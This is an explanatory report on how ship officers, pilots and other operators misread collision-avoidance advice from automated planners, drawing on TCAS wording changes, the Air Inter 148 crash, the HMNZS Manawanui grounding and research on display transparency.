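# Misreading AI manoeuvre advice: how unclear outputs cause wrong joint decisions and how to reduce them

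## How machine advice on manoeuvres reaches the person who acts on it

Manoeuvre advice is a machine's recommendation to change or keep a vehicle's course, speed, height or orbit. Airliners have carried equipment that gives such advice for decades, and comparable software now exists for ships' officers, air traffic controllers and satellite operators. The planner is the software that compares possible manoeuvres and selects one, whether by fixed rules, optimisation or machine learning. The operator is the person who reads the advice, on board or remotely, and accepts it, rejects it or carries it out. The joint decision is what the vehicle finally does, which depends on both the planner and the operator. It can go wrong even when the planner has chosen well, because the operator sees only a small part of what the planner computed and has to work out the rest.

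### One encounter, from sensor to helm

If a ship on a coastal route has another vessel approaching from its starboard (right-hand) side, the ship must give way under the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea.

*Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection* (Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro, 2016) proposed a planner that researchers still build on. Its inputs include a list of nearby vessels' positions and velocities, which come from radar, lidar, cameras and AIS, the radio system on which ships broadcast their position. In this list, the crossing vessel is reduced to a position, a speed and a direction. A lookout might also notice that its crew are hauling nets or that its bow has begun to swing, but a planner can take such details into account only if a sensor detects them and the planner is designed to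 use them. This planner can use some of them. For example, it can increase its safe distance from vessels that are fishing or cannot manoeuvre freely.

Next the planner predicts where each vessel will be. The simplest method multiplies the other vessel's velocity by the elapsed time and adds the result to her last known position, which gives a straight line. *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2019) also assumes straight-line motion and describes the assumption as reasonable for relatively short periods. This prediction doesn't account for the other officer's intentions. She may plan to turn at the next buoy or be about to call on the radio.

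The planner then tries out manoeuvres in simulation. Johansen and colleagues combine 13 course changes, from 90 degrees to port to 90 degrees to starboard in steps of 15, with four engine settings (keep speed, slow, stop, full reverse). That makes 52 candidates, and 2,704 if the ship may switch once from one candidate to another along the way. Each candidate receives a score. If the simulation puts the other vessel at distance $d$ at a future time $t$, and $d$ is no greater than the safe distance $d_{safe}$, the collision risk factor is

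$$R = \frac{1}{|t - t_0|^p}\left(\frac{d_{safe}}{d}\right)^q$$

where $t_0$ is the present. Beyond the safe distance, $R$ is zero. With the typical values $p = 1$ and $q = 4$, passing at half the safe distance scores 16 times as high as passing right at its edge at the same moment, and a danger two minutes away counts half as much as the same danger one minute away.

Collision risk is only one ingredient. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, used a version of this planner with seven costs, among them breaches of the COLREGs and departures from the planned course and speed. The planner adds them up for each candidate trajectory $\tau$ in the situation $S$,

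$$\phi(S,\tau) = \sum_{f \in F} f(S,\tau),$$

and picks the trajectory with the lowest total. A great deal disappears in that sum. The winning manoeuvre may have beaten the runner-up easily or by almost nothing. It may have won because it was safer, or because it stayed closer to the original route. There is also a catch in the timing: the ship follows only five seconds of the winning trajectory before the planner runs again. The long curve on the screen looks like a settled plan, but a new calculation can replace all except its first few seconds.

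More information is lost when the advice is shown on a screen. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues proposed a minimum display with the ship's planned track for the next three six-minute steps, its current and next actions, and the letters "GW" for "give way". In their example of a head-on meeting, the officer learns that the ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard and will give way, but not which other vessels the planner counted as risks, how much room it found for manoeuvre, or whether the sensors were working. The researchers put those items in optional further layers because showing everything at once would probably overload the reader.

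The officer then has to interpret the advice that reaches the bridge. Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, tested this step in a bridge simulator with seven final-year deck officer students, who acted as remote supervisors of eight vessels. When the system called them to a bridge, they had at least 60 seconds before the ship needed to manoeuvre, and a dotted red line on the electronic chart showed the suggested route. In one scenario, two ships approached from starboard. The students thought the line meant turning to port and passing ahead of both, but a ship on that route would have passed astern of the first and then turned to port to leave more distance to the second. The mistake is understandable because a plain line on a chart shows where a ship will go but not when, and whether it passes ahead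 or astern depends on where the other vessel is when their tracks cross.

Finally, the officer acts, either by letting the autopilot follow the route or by taking the helm. Something can go wrong at this step too, even if the officer has understood everything so far.

### What the officer has to rebuild

Human-factors researchers call the mental picture that the officer needs situation awareness. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) quotes the standard definition, which has three steps: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In the crossing encounter, the officer perceives a vessel to starboard on a steady bearing, understands that the two ships are on a collision course and that his own must give way, and projects where both will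 be in six minutes.

An officer with a planner has to do this for the planner's proposed route as well as for the traffic. He needs to see the route, understand its purpose, and foresee how the encounter will unfold if the ship follows it. The students who misread the red line had seen the route and both ships, but they misjudged how the encounter would unfold.

Their ratings are consistent with this. On a scale from 0 to 100, the seven students rated the importance of understanding the system's reasoning at 87 on average. They rated their understanding of how it arrived at its suggestions at 59, and of how it built its picture of the situation at 40. Self-ratings from seven people are weak evidence, but all seven also asked for a function that would simulate how the situation would develop and show the outcome. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*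 (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that participants preferred the display layers that support projection. However, the added layers did not improve all three steps of awareness, and the researchers saw a tendency towards passive decision-making.

### Who acts if the operator does nothing

Operators and machine planners share decisions in four main ways. The machine may only provide information, leaving the operator to find a manoeuvre. It may suggest one action for the operator to carry out. It may prepare the action and wait for approval, or it may go ahead unless the operator vetoes it.

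The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners goes from warning pilots about another aircraft to suggesting a manoeuvre within seconds. According to the *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022), a traffic advisory comes 20 to 48 seconds before the closest point of approach, where the two aircraft are predicted to be nearest each other. It warns the crew to be ready and helps them look for the other aircraft. A resolution advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before that point and gives the pilots a vertical manoeuvre to fly.

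In the study by Jose and colleagues, supervisors could approve the manoeuvre or take over the ship. The students in the simulator had a veto instead, and the autopilot followed the suggested route unless they intervened. If an officer puzzles over an unclear route for a minute, the ship stays on its original, dangerous course under an approval arrangement but turns onto the suggested route under a veto arrangement.

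Official scales of automation do not always specify what happens when nobody responds to a machine's advice. Zhang and colleagues trace the best-known scale to Sheridan and Verplank, who in 1978 set out ten levels from manual work to full computer control. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has four degrees for autonomous ships: a crewed ship with decision support, a remotely controlled ship with crew on board, a remotely controlled ship without crew, and a fully autonomous ship. These degrees mostly describe where the people are, so a buyer who knows a ship's degree still has to ask what happens if nobody responds. The IMO's code for autonomous ships, adopted in May 2026, deals more directly with the operator. Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026) reports that the crew responsible should be able to interpret the system's outputs,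 verify its decisions and override them.

### Fixed rules and machine learning in five fields

Much of the software that gives manoeuvre advice does not use machine learning to choose the manoeuvre. In aircraft, TCAS follows fixed rules, while the newer ACAS Xa uses advisories that engineers have optimised mathematically in advance. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) names TCAS II version 7.1 and the ACAS Xa/Xo family as the only airborne collision avoidance systems that Europe currently mandates. The ship planner in the crossing encounter also follows a fixed procedure, which uses simulation and a scoring formula that its designers wrote.

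Air traffic control adds a step, because the controller must pass the manoeuvre on to a pilot, usually by voice. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Mallard, a research planner that picks from a list of strategies drawn up with experts. It simulates each candidate before issuing it, allowing for varied winds, slow pilot responses and lost radio contact. So far it has gone through walkthroughs with UK controllers and early tests in simplified scenarios. Its designers chose a rule-based design partly because planners that learn by trial and error are hard to inspect and often make constant small corrections, which a controller cannot sensibly read out over the radio.

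Satellite operators receive an alert, called a conjunction data message, when tracking predicts a close approach. They then analyse the risk themselves and decide whether to move the satellite. *CAMmary* (Pavanello, De Maria and colleagues, 2025) reports that SpaceX manoeuvres when the collision probability (the calculated chance of a collision, given the uncertainty in both objects' positions) reaches one in 100,000, or about 12 manoeuvres per satellite a year. Pavanello and colleagues expect manual handling to become unsustainable at such volumes. They describe machine learning as a generally accepted way to automate the risk analysis and the decision to manoeuvre, but consider conventional optimisation preferable for designing the manoeuvre.

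In driverless taxis, which depend most heavily on machine learning, people can also advise the machine. When a Waymo car meets a scene its software cannot resolve, it can send a question to remote staff and use the answer in choosing its next move. The staff member needs to understand the question, because a wrong answer can lead to a wrong manoeuvre, as in a case involving a school bus.

### Why evidence from TCAS still counts

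People misread advice when they receive it, so the method that produced it often makes no difference. For example, SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 11 A1 Contextual Note* describes ACAS Xa as a new way of calculating advisories "without changing the cockpit interface". Pilots who misunderstand an alert from the older system can misunderstand the same alert from ACAS Xa, or from a neural network. Findings about wording, sound, layout and time pressure in older systems therefore still apply. For instance, Drozdowski of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, reported that some pilots increased their vertical speed after a TCAS alert to reduce it.

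The comparison with TCAS is weaker where the operator's task differs. TCAS gives pilots vertical instructions from a small, fixed vocabulary, and they have trained to respond at once. A ship planner can draw a route that no officer has seen before, which the officer must then judge. Records of TCAS responses are therefore little help in working out how much explanation such an officer needs or how well people spot a bad route. A learned planner may also fail in situations that nobody anticipated, and its behaviour can change after retraining, so experience with it is a less reliable guide to its future behaviour than experience with fixed rules. The ship experiments do not fill this gap, because the "AI" in the student simulator was a mock-up whose routes an experienced navigator had chosen, and Jose and colleagues tested a planner with a fixed formula.

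### What counts as a misreading

A misreading occurs when someone takes a message to mean something other than what the planner's output meant. For example, if the planner proposes a turn to starboard that will take the ship astern of a crossing vessel, an officer who believes the route passes ahead of that vessel has misread the message.

Failures other than misreading can lead to the same collision. If an officer understands the proposed turn and follows it, but the crossing vessel alters course and makes the turn dangerous, the advice was bad. If the radar already showed the vessel altering course and the officer did not look because the machine had made a recommendation, the failure is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine without enough checking. An officer who understands and agrees with the proposal but turns the wheel the wrong way has made a slip in execution. These failures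 need different remedies, since a clearer label may prevent a misreading but will not improve the planner's prediction or make anyone look at the radar.

Real cases can combine these failures. The route that the students misread was also deliberately sub-optimal. It would not have caused a collision, but better solutions existed. A student who refused it because they thought it passed ahead of both ships would have made a defensible choice for a mistaken reason. A log of the ship's movements is not enough to identify that mistake or to distinguish a misreading from a slip, so investigators also have to find out what the operator thought the message meant.

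### Four outcomes

Advice can be sound or unsound, and the operator can follow or refuse it, so there are four possible combinations. Soundness here depends on what could be known at the time, since sound advice can end badly and unsound advice can turn out harmless.

| | Sound advice | Unsound advice |
|---|---|---|
| Operator follows it | Correct acceptance | Incorrect acceptance |
| Operator refuses it | Incorrect rejection | Correct rejection |

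Misreading has no cell of its own because it can lead to the outcome in any cell. An officer may refuse a good route because it seems to pass too close ahead, or accept a poor one because it seems to pass safely astern. A misunderstanding can also lead to the right action by luck.

An operator can mean to comply and do the opposite, like the pilots who climbed or descended faster when they should have slowed. They would say they accepted the advice, but the flight data would show a departure from it, just as if they had refused. Anyone who counts outcomes, for instance to calculate a rate of joint error, should therefore record intention and action separately.

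Counting wrong decisions also requires an independent judgement of the advice. In the study by Jose and colleagues, four experienced mariners accepted the proposed manoeuvre in 12 of 16 decisions. Three of the four refusals came in one scenario with two head-on encounters, where the mariners wanted to contact the other vessels and choose a manoeuvre that broke a COLREG rule. They gave no sign of having misread the proposal. Whether those refusals were correct depends on what the other vessels would have agreed to, but in the simulation those vessels only followed straight lines.

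## Finding the points at which advice can be misread

A designer can look for possible misreadings while a message is still a draft, whereas investigators can ask how an operator understood it only after something has gone wrong, and only if the operator survived. The designer writes out the message exactly as the operator will see or hear it, including abbreviations, and checks each of five elements for a second meaning.

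| Element | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Direction | Which way should the vehicle go, and could a reader take it the opposite way? |
| Quantity and unit | What does the number count: degrees, knots, feet, feet per minute? |
| Frame of reference | Where does the measurement start: the present heading, north, the ground, another moving vehicle? |
| Time of action | When does the manoeuvre begin, and what ends it? |
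| Status | Is this a proposal, an order, or something the machine is already doing? |

For each element of the advice, the designer writes down the intended meaning and every other meaning a hurried reader could take from the same words or symbols. At the first element, this check would have caught the problem with the TCAS alert that some pilots responded to by manoeuvring in the wrong direction. The alert's wording has since changed.

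The designer next works out what the vehicle would do under each reading. A second meaning can stay if it leads to the same manoeuvre. If it leads to a different one, the designer needs to know how the operator would discover the mistake, and whether they would do so in time to correct it.

People who drafted a message already know what it means, so the sheet should also go to operators who have never seen the design. Even then, the check finds only the readings that somebody involved can imagine. It also examines each message separately, so it will miss contradictions between instructions that are each clear on their own.

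### Air Inter 148 and the number 33

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a wooded mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the aircraft had started down at the correct distance from the airport but was descending at 3,300 feet a minute when the approach called for about 800.

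An A320 pilot can set the autopilot's descent as a rate in feet per minute (vertical speed mode) or as an angle in degrees (flight path angle mode). In 1992 the two modes shared one knob and one display window. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus A320-111*, an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet a minute appeared as "-33", because the display left off the last two zeros. Letters in the window showed the mode, but they were a third the size of the numerals. The two settings also felt the same to dial in, since both took 33 clicks of the knob, or slightly more than one full turn.

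The two settings produce very different descents. At a ground speed of 150 knots, an aircraft covers

$$\frac{150 \times 6{,}076}{60} \approx 15{,}190 \text{ feet per minute},$$

and on a path 3.3 degrees below the horizontal it loses

$$15{,}190 \times \tan 3.3^\circ \approx 880 \text{ feet per minute}.$$

Descending at 3,300 feet a minute at the same speed means a path of about 12 degrees, nearly four times as steep.

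The captain had correctly converted the 5.5 per cent slope on the approach chart to 3.3 degrees and announced that angle in his briefing. The controller then gave the crew headings to follow to the final approach. On the A320, one button switched the autopilot between two pairs of modes: heading with vertical speed, and ground track with flight path angle. A pilot following headings was therefore also in vertical speed mode. Air Inter's procedure was to switch pairs before the last turn, but the Commission thought the captain might have delayed this to make the controller's headings easier to follow. The turn was then too tight, and both pilots concentrated on getting back to the approach track. The aircraft hit the mountain just under a minute after it began to descend.

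The Commission was almost certain that the autopilot was in vertical speed mode, but it could not establish how 3,300 feet a minute came to be set. It considered two explanations quite probable. The crew may have believed they were in flight path angle mode, either because they forgot to switch modes or because they pressed an identical button beside the knob, which changed the altitude display to metres. Or the captain may have known he was in vertical speed mode and mechanically dialled 33, the number from his briefing. The Commission could not rule out a faulty button or a corrupted setting inside the equipment, but thought this much less likely.

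Airbus later changed the window to display "-3300". This addresses both of the likelier explanations, that the pilot forgot the mode or that he dialled the number from memory, because four digits would look wrong to a pilot expecting 3.3. It would not help if the setting were corrupted on its way to the autopilot, because the window would still display the number the pilot had chosen.

The check would also have picked out other messages on the same flight. Shortly before the descent, the controller told the crew that they were passing to the right of ANDLO, where the final approach began. Seen from the aircraft, it was the left, and neither pilot queried it. Earlier, he had told them they were "number one" for the approach to runway 05, which they could take as clearance either to fly straight in or to fly the full procedure with its outbound leg. The Commission found that ambiguities between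 the crew and the controller delayed the crew's change of plan, which added to the rush at the end, but it did not say that either message caused the steep descent.

### One ship, two directions on the radar

A ship's radar can draw a line, or vector, from each vessel it tracks to show where that vessel will be a few minutes later. The officer can choose a true vector, which shows the vessel's own course and speed, or a relative vector, which shows the vessel's motion as seen from the officer's moving ship. The radar calculates the relative vector by subtracting the ship's velocity from the tracked vessel's velocity.

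Suppose that the officer's ship is heading north at 10 knots. Another vessel is 6 nautical miles to the east and 2.5 to the north, and she is moving west at 12 knots and north at 5, which makes a speed of 13 knots on a course of 293 degrees. If the first number in each pair is speed towards the east and the second is speed towards the north, then

$$\mathbf{v}_{rel} = \mathbf{v}_{target} - \mathbf{v}_{own} = (-12,\ 5) - (0,\ 10) = (-12,\ -5).$$

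The true vector points west and slightly north, and the relative vector points west and slightly south, on a bearing of 247 degrees. Both represent a speed of 13 knots. The relative vector runs straight to the officer's ship, and the two vessels will collide in 30 minutes if neither changes course or speed.

An officer who mistakes the true vector for a relative one will think the situation is much safer than it is. If he extends the line, it crosses his bow 5 miles ahead and never comes nearer than 4.6 miles, but his own ship will reach that crossing point at the same moment as the other vessel.

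The opposite mistake, reading a relative vector as a true one, can make the officer apply the wrong rule. If his ship is heading north at 12 knots and catching up with a vessel heading north at 6, that vessel's relative vector points south. If he reads it as a true vector, he will think the vessel is coming towards him. Under the COLREGs, two power-driven vessels meeting head-on both turn to starboard, but a vessel being overtaken should hold her course and speed. He would then wait for a turn that the other officer has no reason to make.

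A planner adds to this problem when it draws a suggested route. The route is a true track over the chart, so if the surrounding vessels carry relative vectors, the screen mixes two frames of reference and the points where the lines cross don't show where the vessels' paths will cross. If every vector is true, the officer still has to know when each vessel will reach the crossing, which is where the deck officer students with the dotted red line went wrong. Printing the distance at the closest point of approach beside the target is safer than drawing a line, because that distance is the same in both frames and an officer who confuses the vectors can still rely on it.

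### HMNZS Manawanui and mode confusion

The person who drafts a message knows whether the machine is proposing a manoeuvre or already carrying it out, and can easily forget that the reader may not. The New Zealand navy survey ship HMNZS Manawanui was lost after its crew made a similar mistake about whether they or the autopilot had control, although no planner was advising them.

On 5 October 2024 the ship was surveying the sea near a reef off Upolu, in Samoa. She steered with azimuth thrusters, propeller units that swivel to push in any direction. The officers turned her by hand at the end of some survey lines and used the autopilot in between. According to the reconstruction from voyage recorder data in the New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry*, the ship switched between hand steering and autopilot four times in nine minutes. The last change, at 18:13:08, put her on autopilot on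 a heading of 340 degrees, towards the reef.

At 18:14:47 the officer in charge of the ship moved the controls to turn to starboard. The autopilot held 340 degrees and the thrusters did not respond. Just over a minute later, he told the officer supervising him that there was "no steering to starboard". They tried the bow thruster, and then full power astern. By 18:17:00 he had ordered 100 per cent power on both thrusters, which were still pushing the ship ahead. The ship first struck the reef at 18:17:59, after speeding up from about 6 knots to 10.7. Nearly ten minutes later, somebody on the bridge asked about taking the ship out of autopilot, and the crew regained control of the thrusters within seconds. Everyone got off before the ship sank.

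The inquiry found no evidence of a steering or power failure. The navy's chief, Rear Admiral Garin Golding, said the crew thought the thrusters had failed when in fact the autopilot was still controlling the ship, the German broadcaster DW reported. The crew could still have regained control in time if they had started the drill for a thruster failure when the ship failed to turn, because the drill's first step is to take the ship out of autopilot.

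Researchers call this mode confusion. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots and their automation, described it in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995). In its simplest form, a person does something that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. The officer did this when he moved controls that would have turned the ship under hand steering. The Air Inter crew made the same kind of error if they forgot to switch modes, but not if the captain knew the mode and dialled the wrong number from memory.

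Sarter and Woods were also concerned about machines that change mode by themselves. An operator who has touched nothing can then be wrong about what the machine is doing because they failed to notice the change. The A320's autopilot could change mode in this way. The A320 approaching Strasbourg was flying at 190 knots when it hit the mountain. With the flaps as they were on that approach, the autopilot would have abandoned the selected vertical speed by itself if the airspeed had reached 204 knots.

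A ship planner that sometimes waits for approval and sometimes acts unless the officer vetoes it carries the same risk. If the screen shows the same words in both modes, the officer has to remember which mode is active.

### Human error or poor design

People who blame such accidents on human error can point to the warnings the crews missed. On the Strasbourg approach, the vertical speed display should have turned amber about 40 seconds before the impact. The captain extended the airbrakes because the airspeed was rising, but he did not ask why. The procedure also required the crew to compare height with distance at set points, and 9 miles from the radio beacon they were about 550 feet too low. Nothing on the cockpit recording suggests that either pilot made the comparison. Other crews using the same panel usually caught such slips quickly. The officer on Manawanui's bridge had turned the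 same ship by hand a few minutes earlier. A better label would not have made any of these people carry out the checks they skipped.

The argument for blaming design starts from how often different crews made the same mode error on the same panel, which one captain's failings explain poorly. The Commission of Investigation learned that pilots training on the A320 made this kind of error fairly often. Reports from airline service suggested that it went unnoticed for some time about once in every 100,000 flying hours, or about ten times a year in a fleet flying a million hours annually.

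The Commission also found specific faults in the layout. The mode button was some distance from the knob, so a pilot could easily be interrupted between using one and using the other. People under pressure drop the steps that seem least important, and pressing the mode button could seem unimportant because turning and pulling the knob was enough to make the aircraft descend. Airbus taught pilots to check every selection on the main flight display, but that display showed the mode without the selected vertical speed or angle.

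Neither argument is complete. In *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993), the Commission of Investigation listed the crew's poor cross-checking alongside displays that did too little to alert crews to their own errors, and declined to rank them. It also said it could not demonstrate a direct link between the layout and this accident. The New Zealand Defence Force inquiry named "a series of human errors" as the direct cause of the grounding and also listed 12 contributing factors, including training, supervision and haste. It chose not to look for a single root cause because that would have drawn attention away from how the factors combined.

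The design argument is more useful to someone deciding whether to build or buy an interface. They cannot choose who will be on watch or how tired those people will be, but they can change a label, and doing so does not imply that the last crew were blameless. Training and procedures still matter, partly because they can change sooner. Before the extra zeros were added to the window, the French aviation authority had already warned airlines about confusing the two modes and asked them to review their crew procedures. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* (1993) records that it did so within a month of the crash.

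### Checking "Alter 20 starboard"

Suppose a ship is heading 350 degrees at 15 knots and its planner displays the message "Alter 20 starboard". The message is a proposal to change course by 20 degrees to the right, to 010 degrees, starting now. It still needs the officer's approval.

| Element | Another possible reading | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | None likely from the word itself | The ship turns right, as intended |
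| Quantity and unit | Steer a course of 020 degrees | The ship turns 30 degrees instead of 20 |
| Quantity and unit | Put the rudder over by 20 degrees | The ship keeps turning until someone gives another order |
| Frame of reference | 20 degrees from the planned course of 345 degrees | The ship steadies on 005 degrees |
| Time of action | Turn at the next waypoint, three minutes ahead | The ship runs on for three-quarters of a mile first |
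| Status | The autopilot is already turning | Nobody turns the ship |

"Starboard" passes the check because it means the ship's own right-hand side, whichever way the reader is facing. An arrow beside the word might fail, because if the ship were heading south on a chart with north at the top, a turn to starboard would take it towards the left of the screen.

The rudder reading is the one a designer without sea experience is most likely to miss. "Starboard twenty" is a normal order to a helmsman and sets the rudder angle. If the ship then turns at 30 degrees a minute, she will pass 010 degrees after 40 seconds and keep turning.

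Advice can also be misread if the planner recalculates every few seconds, as the ship planner that Jose and colleagues tested does. Halfway through the turn, the ship is heading 000 degrees. If the screen still displays "20", the officer cannot tell whether this is the original instruction or a new one to turn 20 degrees from the present heading, which would take the ship to 020 degrees. If the number has dropped to 10, the officer must work out whether the planner is counting down the remaining turn or has revised its advice.

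The designer then compares how soon the officer would notice each mistake. An officer who has put the rudder over can see the ship swinging too far within a minute or so. An officer who thinks the autopilot is already turning sees a steady heading, as he would in the first seconds of a slow turn, and the ship gets closer to the other vessel while he waits. The designer therefore needs to address status first. Displaying the new course, 010 degrees, would remove the doubt about quantity and frame of reference, but the officer would still not know whether he was supposed to make the turn.

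## Wording and displaying the instruction

### "Adjust vertical speed, adjust"

In version 7.0 of TCAS, which became compulsory in Europe in 2000, the most common resolution advisory was the spoken phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". Pilots were always supposed to respond by climbing or descending more slowly, or by levelling off, but some climbed or descended faster instead.

The advisory usually arose in ordinary traffic. Suppose a controller clears one aircraft to climb to 26,000 feet while another flies level at 27,000. TCAS takes no account of the clearance, so if the first aircraft is climbing fast, the system calculates that the two may collide. Version 7.0 would then advise the pilot to limit the climb to 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet a minute, which resolved the conflict with little disruption to the controller's plan. The voice message did not give the limit or the direction of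 the change. On most aircraft the pilot read the limit from the vertical speed display, where a red area marked the speeds to avoid and a green area the speeds to fly.

EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin* (2003) describes an Airbus A320 that was climbing at about 3,300 feet a minute when a TCAS advisory limited its climb to 1,000. The crew instead increased it to more than 6,000. TCAS then strengthened the advisory to "Descend", and the crew followed it, but the aircraft still overshot its cleared height by 1,200 feet. It passed 300 feet vertically and 0.8 nautical miles horizontally from the other aircraft. In simulations of the correct response, the A320 levelled off as planned and the other crew received no advisory. *CP115 (LOLO) Evaluation Report* (Arino, Vallauri and colleagues, 2007) describes a similar case from February 2005, in which another A320 climbed at 7,500 feet a minute instead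 of 1,000. At their closest, the two aircraft were at the same height and 1.6 nautical miles apart.

Even a less violent mistake uses up the available space quickly. If a pilot climbs at 4,000 feet a minute for 20 seconds when the limit is 1,000, the aircraft ends up too high by

$$\frac{(4{,}000 - 1{,}000) \times 20}{60} = 1{,}000 \text{ feet},$$

which is the whole vertical gap that the controller had planned between the two aircraft.

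### How analysts found the pattern

Pilots who made this mistake often believed that they had followed the advisory, so analysts could not rely on pilots' reports alone and also used flight recordings, controllers' reports and incident investigations. EUROCONTROL counted at least 12 opposite responses in 14 months. IFALPA's *TCAS version 7.1* (2012), a leaflet from the international federation of airline pilots, gives a later figure of as many as 23 incorrect responses a year. The two counts do not show that the problem grew, because counts also rise when more airlines look for cases.

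One major European airline told EUROCONTROL that about 4 per cent of its pilots' initial responses were in the wrong direction, although most pilots corrected themselves quickly. The advisory made up about two-thirds of all resolution advisories in European airspace, so even a low error rate led to regular incidents.

Arino and colleagues estimated how many collisions might follow. In 2004 and 2005, reports from France contained 15 opposite responses that took an aircraft through its cleared height, over 3.93 million flight hours:

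$$\frac{15}{3.93 \times 10^6} \approx 3.8 \times 10^{-6} \text{ per flight hour.}$$

They then estimated the chance that such an event would end in a collision. The aircraft had missed each other by an average of 550 feet vertically and 1.06 nautical miles horizontally. A near mid-air collision means a miss of less than 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, and the researchers assumed that one in ten of those would be an actual collision:

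$$\frac{100}{550} \times \frac{500}{1.06 \times 6{,}076} \times \frac{1}{10} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-3}.$$

Multiplying the two results gives 5.4 collisions per billion flight hours, or about one every 15 years in Europe. The tolerable rate for catastrophic events caused by equipment was one per billion hours. The estimate is rough because it is based on 15 incidents and uses average distances to judge how often aircraft come much closer than average. Even if the estimate was five times too high, the actual rate was still slightly above the limit.

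### Why the words and the display failed together

The ambiguous wording was meant to fix an earlier problem. In the previous version of TCAS, the voice said "Reduce climb" or "Reduce descent", and some crews seem to have missed the first word. A pilot who hears only "climb" will do the opposite of what the full phrase means. The new phrase removed that danger, but it no longer indicated a direction.

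Pilots therefore had to get the direction from the display, where the green area could mislead them. The green area lay above zero on a "Climb" advisory, when the pilot pulled back on the stick, and below zero on a "Descend" advisory, when the pilot pushed forward. Some pilots learned to react to which side of zero the green was on, but this was the wrong response whenever TCAS only limited the rate of a climb or descent.

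| Advisory | Green area | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| "Climb" | Above zero | Pull |
| "Descend" | Below zero | Push |
| "Adjust vertical speed", climbing, limit 0 | Below zero | Push |
| "Adjust vertical speed", climbing, limit 500, 1,000 or 2,000 | Above zero | Push |

Data from one airline's A320 fleet can be used to separate the effect of the display from that of the words. When the vertical speed limit was zero, fewer than 1 per cent of responses were in the wrong direction, compared with 4 to 7 per cent when it was 500, 1,000 or 2,000 feet a minute. The spoken phrase was the same for all four limits, so it cannot account for the difference, though the position of the green area can. Better words might still have prevented some of the errors, because a pilot who misread the green area heard nothing that contradicted the misreading.

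Training had encouraged the habit. The airline that reported the 4 per cent error rate practised only "Climb" and "Descend" scenarios in its simulators, partly because an "Adjust vertical speed" advisory was hard to produce on demand. Air France and Lufthansa later improved their training and ran campaigns about this mistake, but some pilots still responded in the opposite direction to the advisory. Arino and colleagues concluded that training could reduce the problem but not solve it.

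While the redesign was under way, regulators had to rely on reminders. EASA's *Misinterpretation of ACAS Resolution Advisory (RA) Aural Annunciation Messages* (2009) told crews that "Adjust vertical speed" always meant a reduction, which the phrase itself left out, and that they should always check the display. Some pilots had misread that display, but the advice to check it was sound for anyone who moved the needle into the green area instead of judging by which side of zero it was on.

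### "Level off, level off"

The replacement in version 7.1 is "Level off, level off", which always means a vertical speed of zero. It works for both climbing and descending aircraft because pilots already level off at the end of every climb and descent, and know which way to move the controls. The European Union required version 7.1 on new aircraft from March 2012 and on existing ones by December 2015.

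Airbus and the French air navigation service had compared the two advisories in 2006, using an A320 simulator in Toulouse. Nineteen pilots from seven airlines flew between Paris and Frankfurt and received up to seven advisories. The experimenters changed the TCAS logic during the cruise so that each flight could include both the old advisory and the new one. Pilots began to respond to "Level off" after about 2.2 seconds on average, close to their time for "Climb" and "Descend". They took about 3 seconds for most of the old advisories and 4.5 seconds for the one that limited the climb to 2,000 feet a minute.

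Eighteen of the 19 pilots preferred the new advisory and one had no preference. Eleven felt that the old phrase gave them no direction at all. One pilot, told to descend more slowly, pushed the stick forward and descended faster until his colleague warned him, which was the error the experiment was studying. He was a native English speaker, so weak English does not explain the mistake. The pilots knew from the briefing that they would meet a new advisory, which may have biased the results in its favour, and 19 pilots are too few to measure how far an error rate of a few per cent has fallen.

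The change had drawbacks. The graded limits let an aircraft keep climbing slowly towards its cleared height, which suited the controller. An aircraft that obeys "Level off" may stop hundreds of feet short and have to resume its climb later. Six of the 19 pilots saw some advantage in the old advisory's closer fit with the controller's clearance, though all six preferred the new one. The graded limits also gave TCAS more options when an aircraft had one aircraft above it and another below. For these rare encounters, Arino and colleagues calculated a slightly higher risk with the new advisory.

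However, the old limits did not always fit the clearance in practice. Pilots tended to hold the permitted speed until TCAS announced that the conflict was over. A pilot limited to 500 feet a minute might therefore climb slowly past the cleared height, which could trigger an advisory in the aircraft above. In one set of simulations, the new advisory reduced the collision risk from 20.8 to 20.5 per cent of the risk without TCAS. The researchers expected the gain to be larger in service, because no pilot in the simulations flew the wrong way.

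### Did the new wording work?

Early results were mixed. The ACAS II Bulletin *Level off, level off* (2014) reported that some climbing pilots began to descend instead of stopping at level flight, and that some descending pilots began to climb, sometimes at significant rates. Unlike in the old error, these pilots moved in the right direction but went too far, which could create a conflict with a third aircraft.

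A later radar study, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), examined a year of recordings from central and western Europe. Its original scoring method assessed responses eight seconds after a first "Level off" advisory, and classed 41 per cent of those by descending aircraft and 42 per cent of those by climbing aircraft as opposite to the advisory. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that the new wording had failed.

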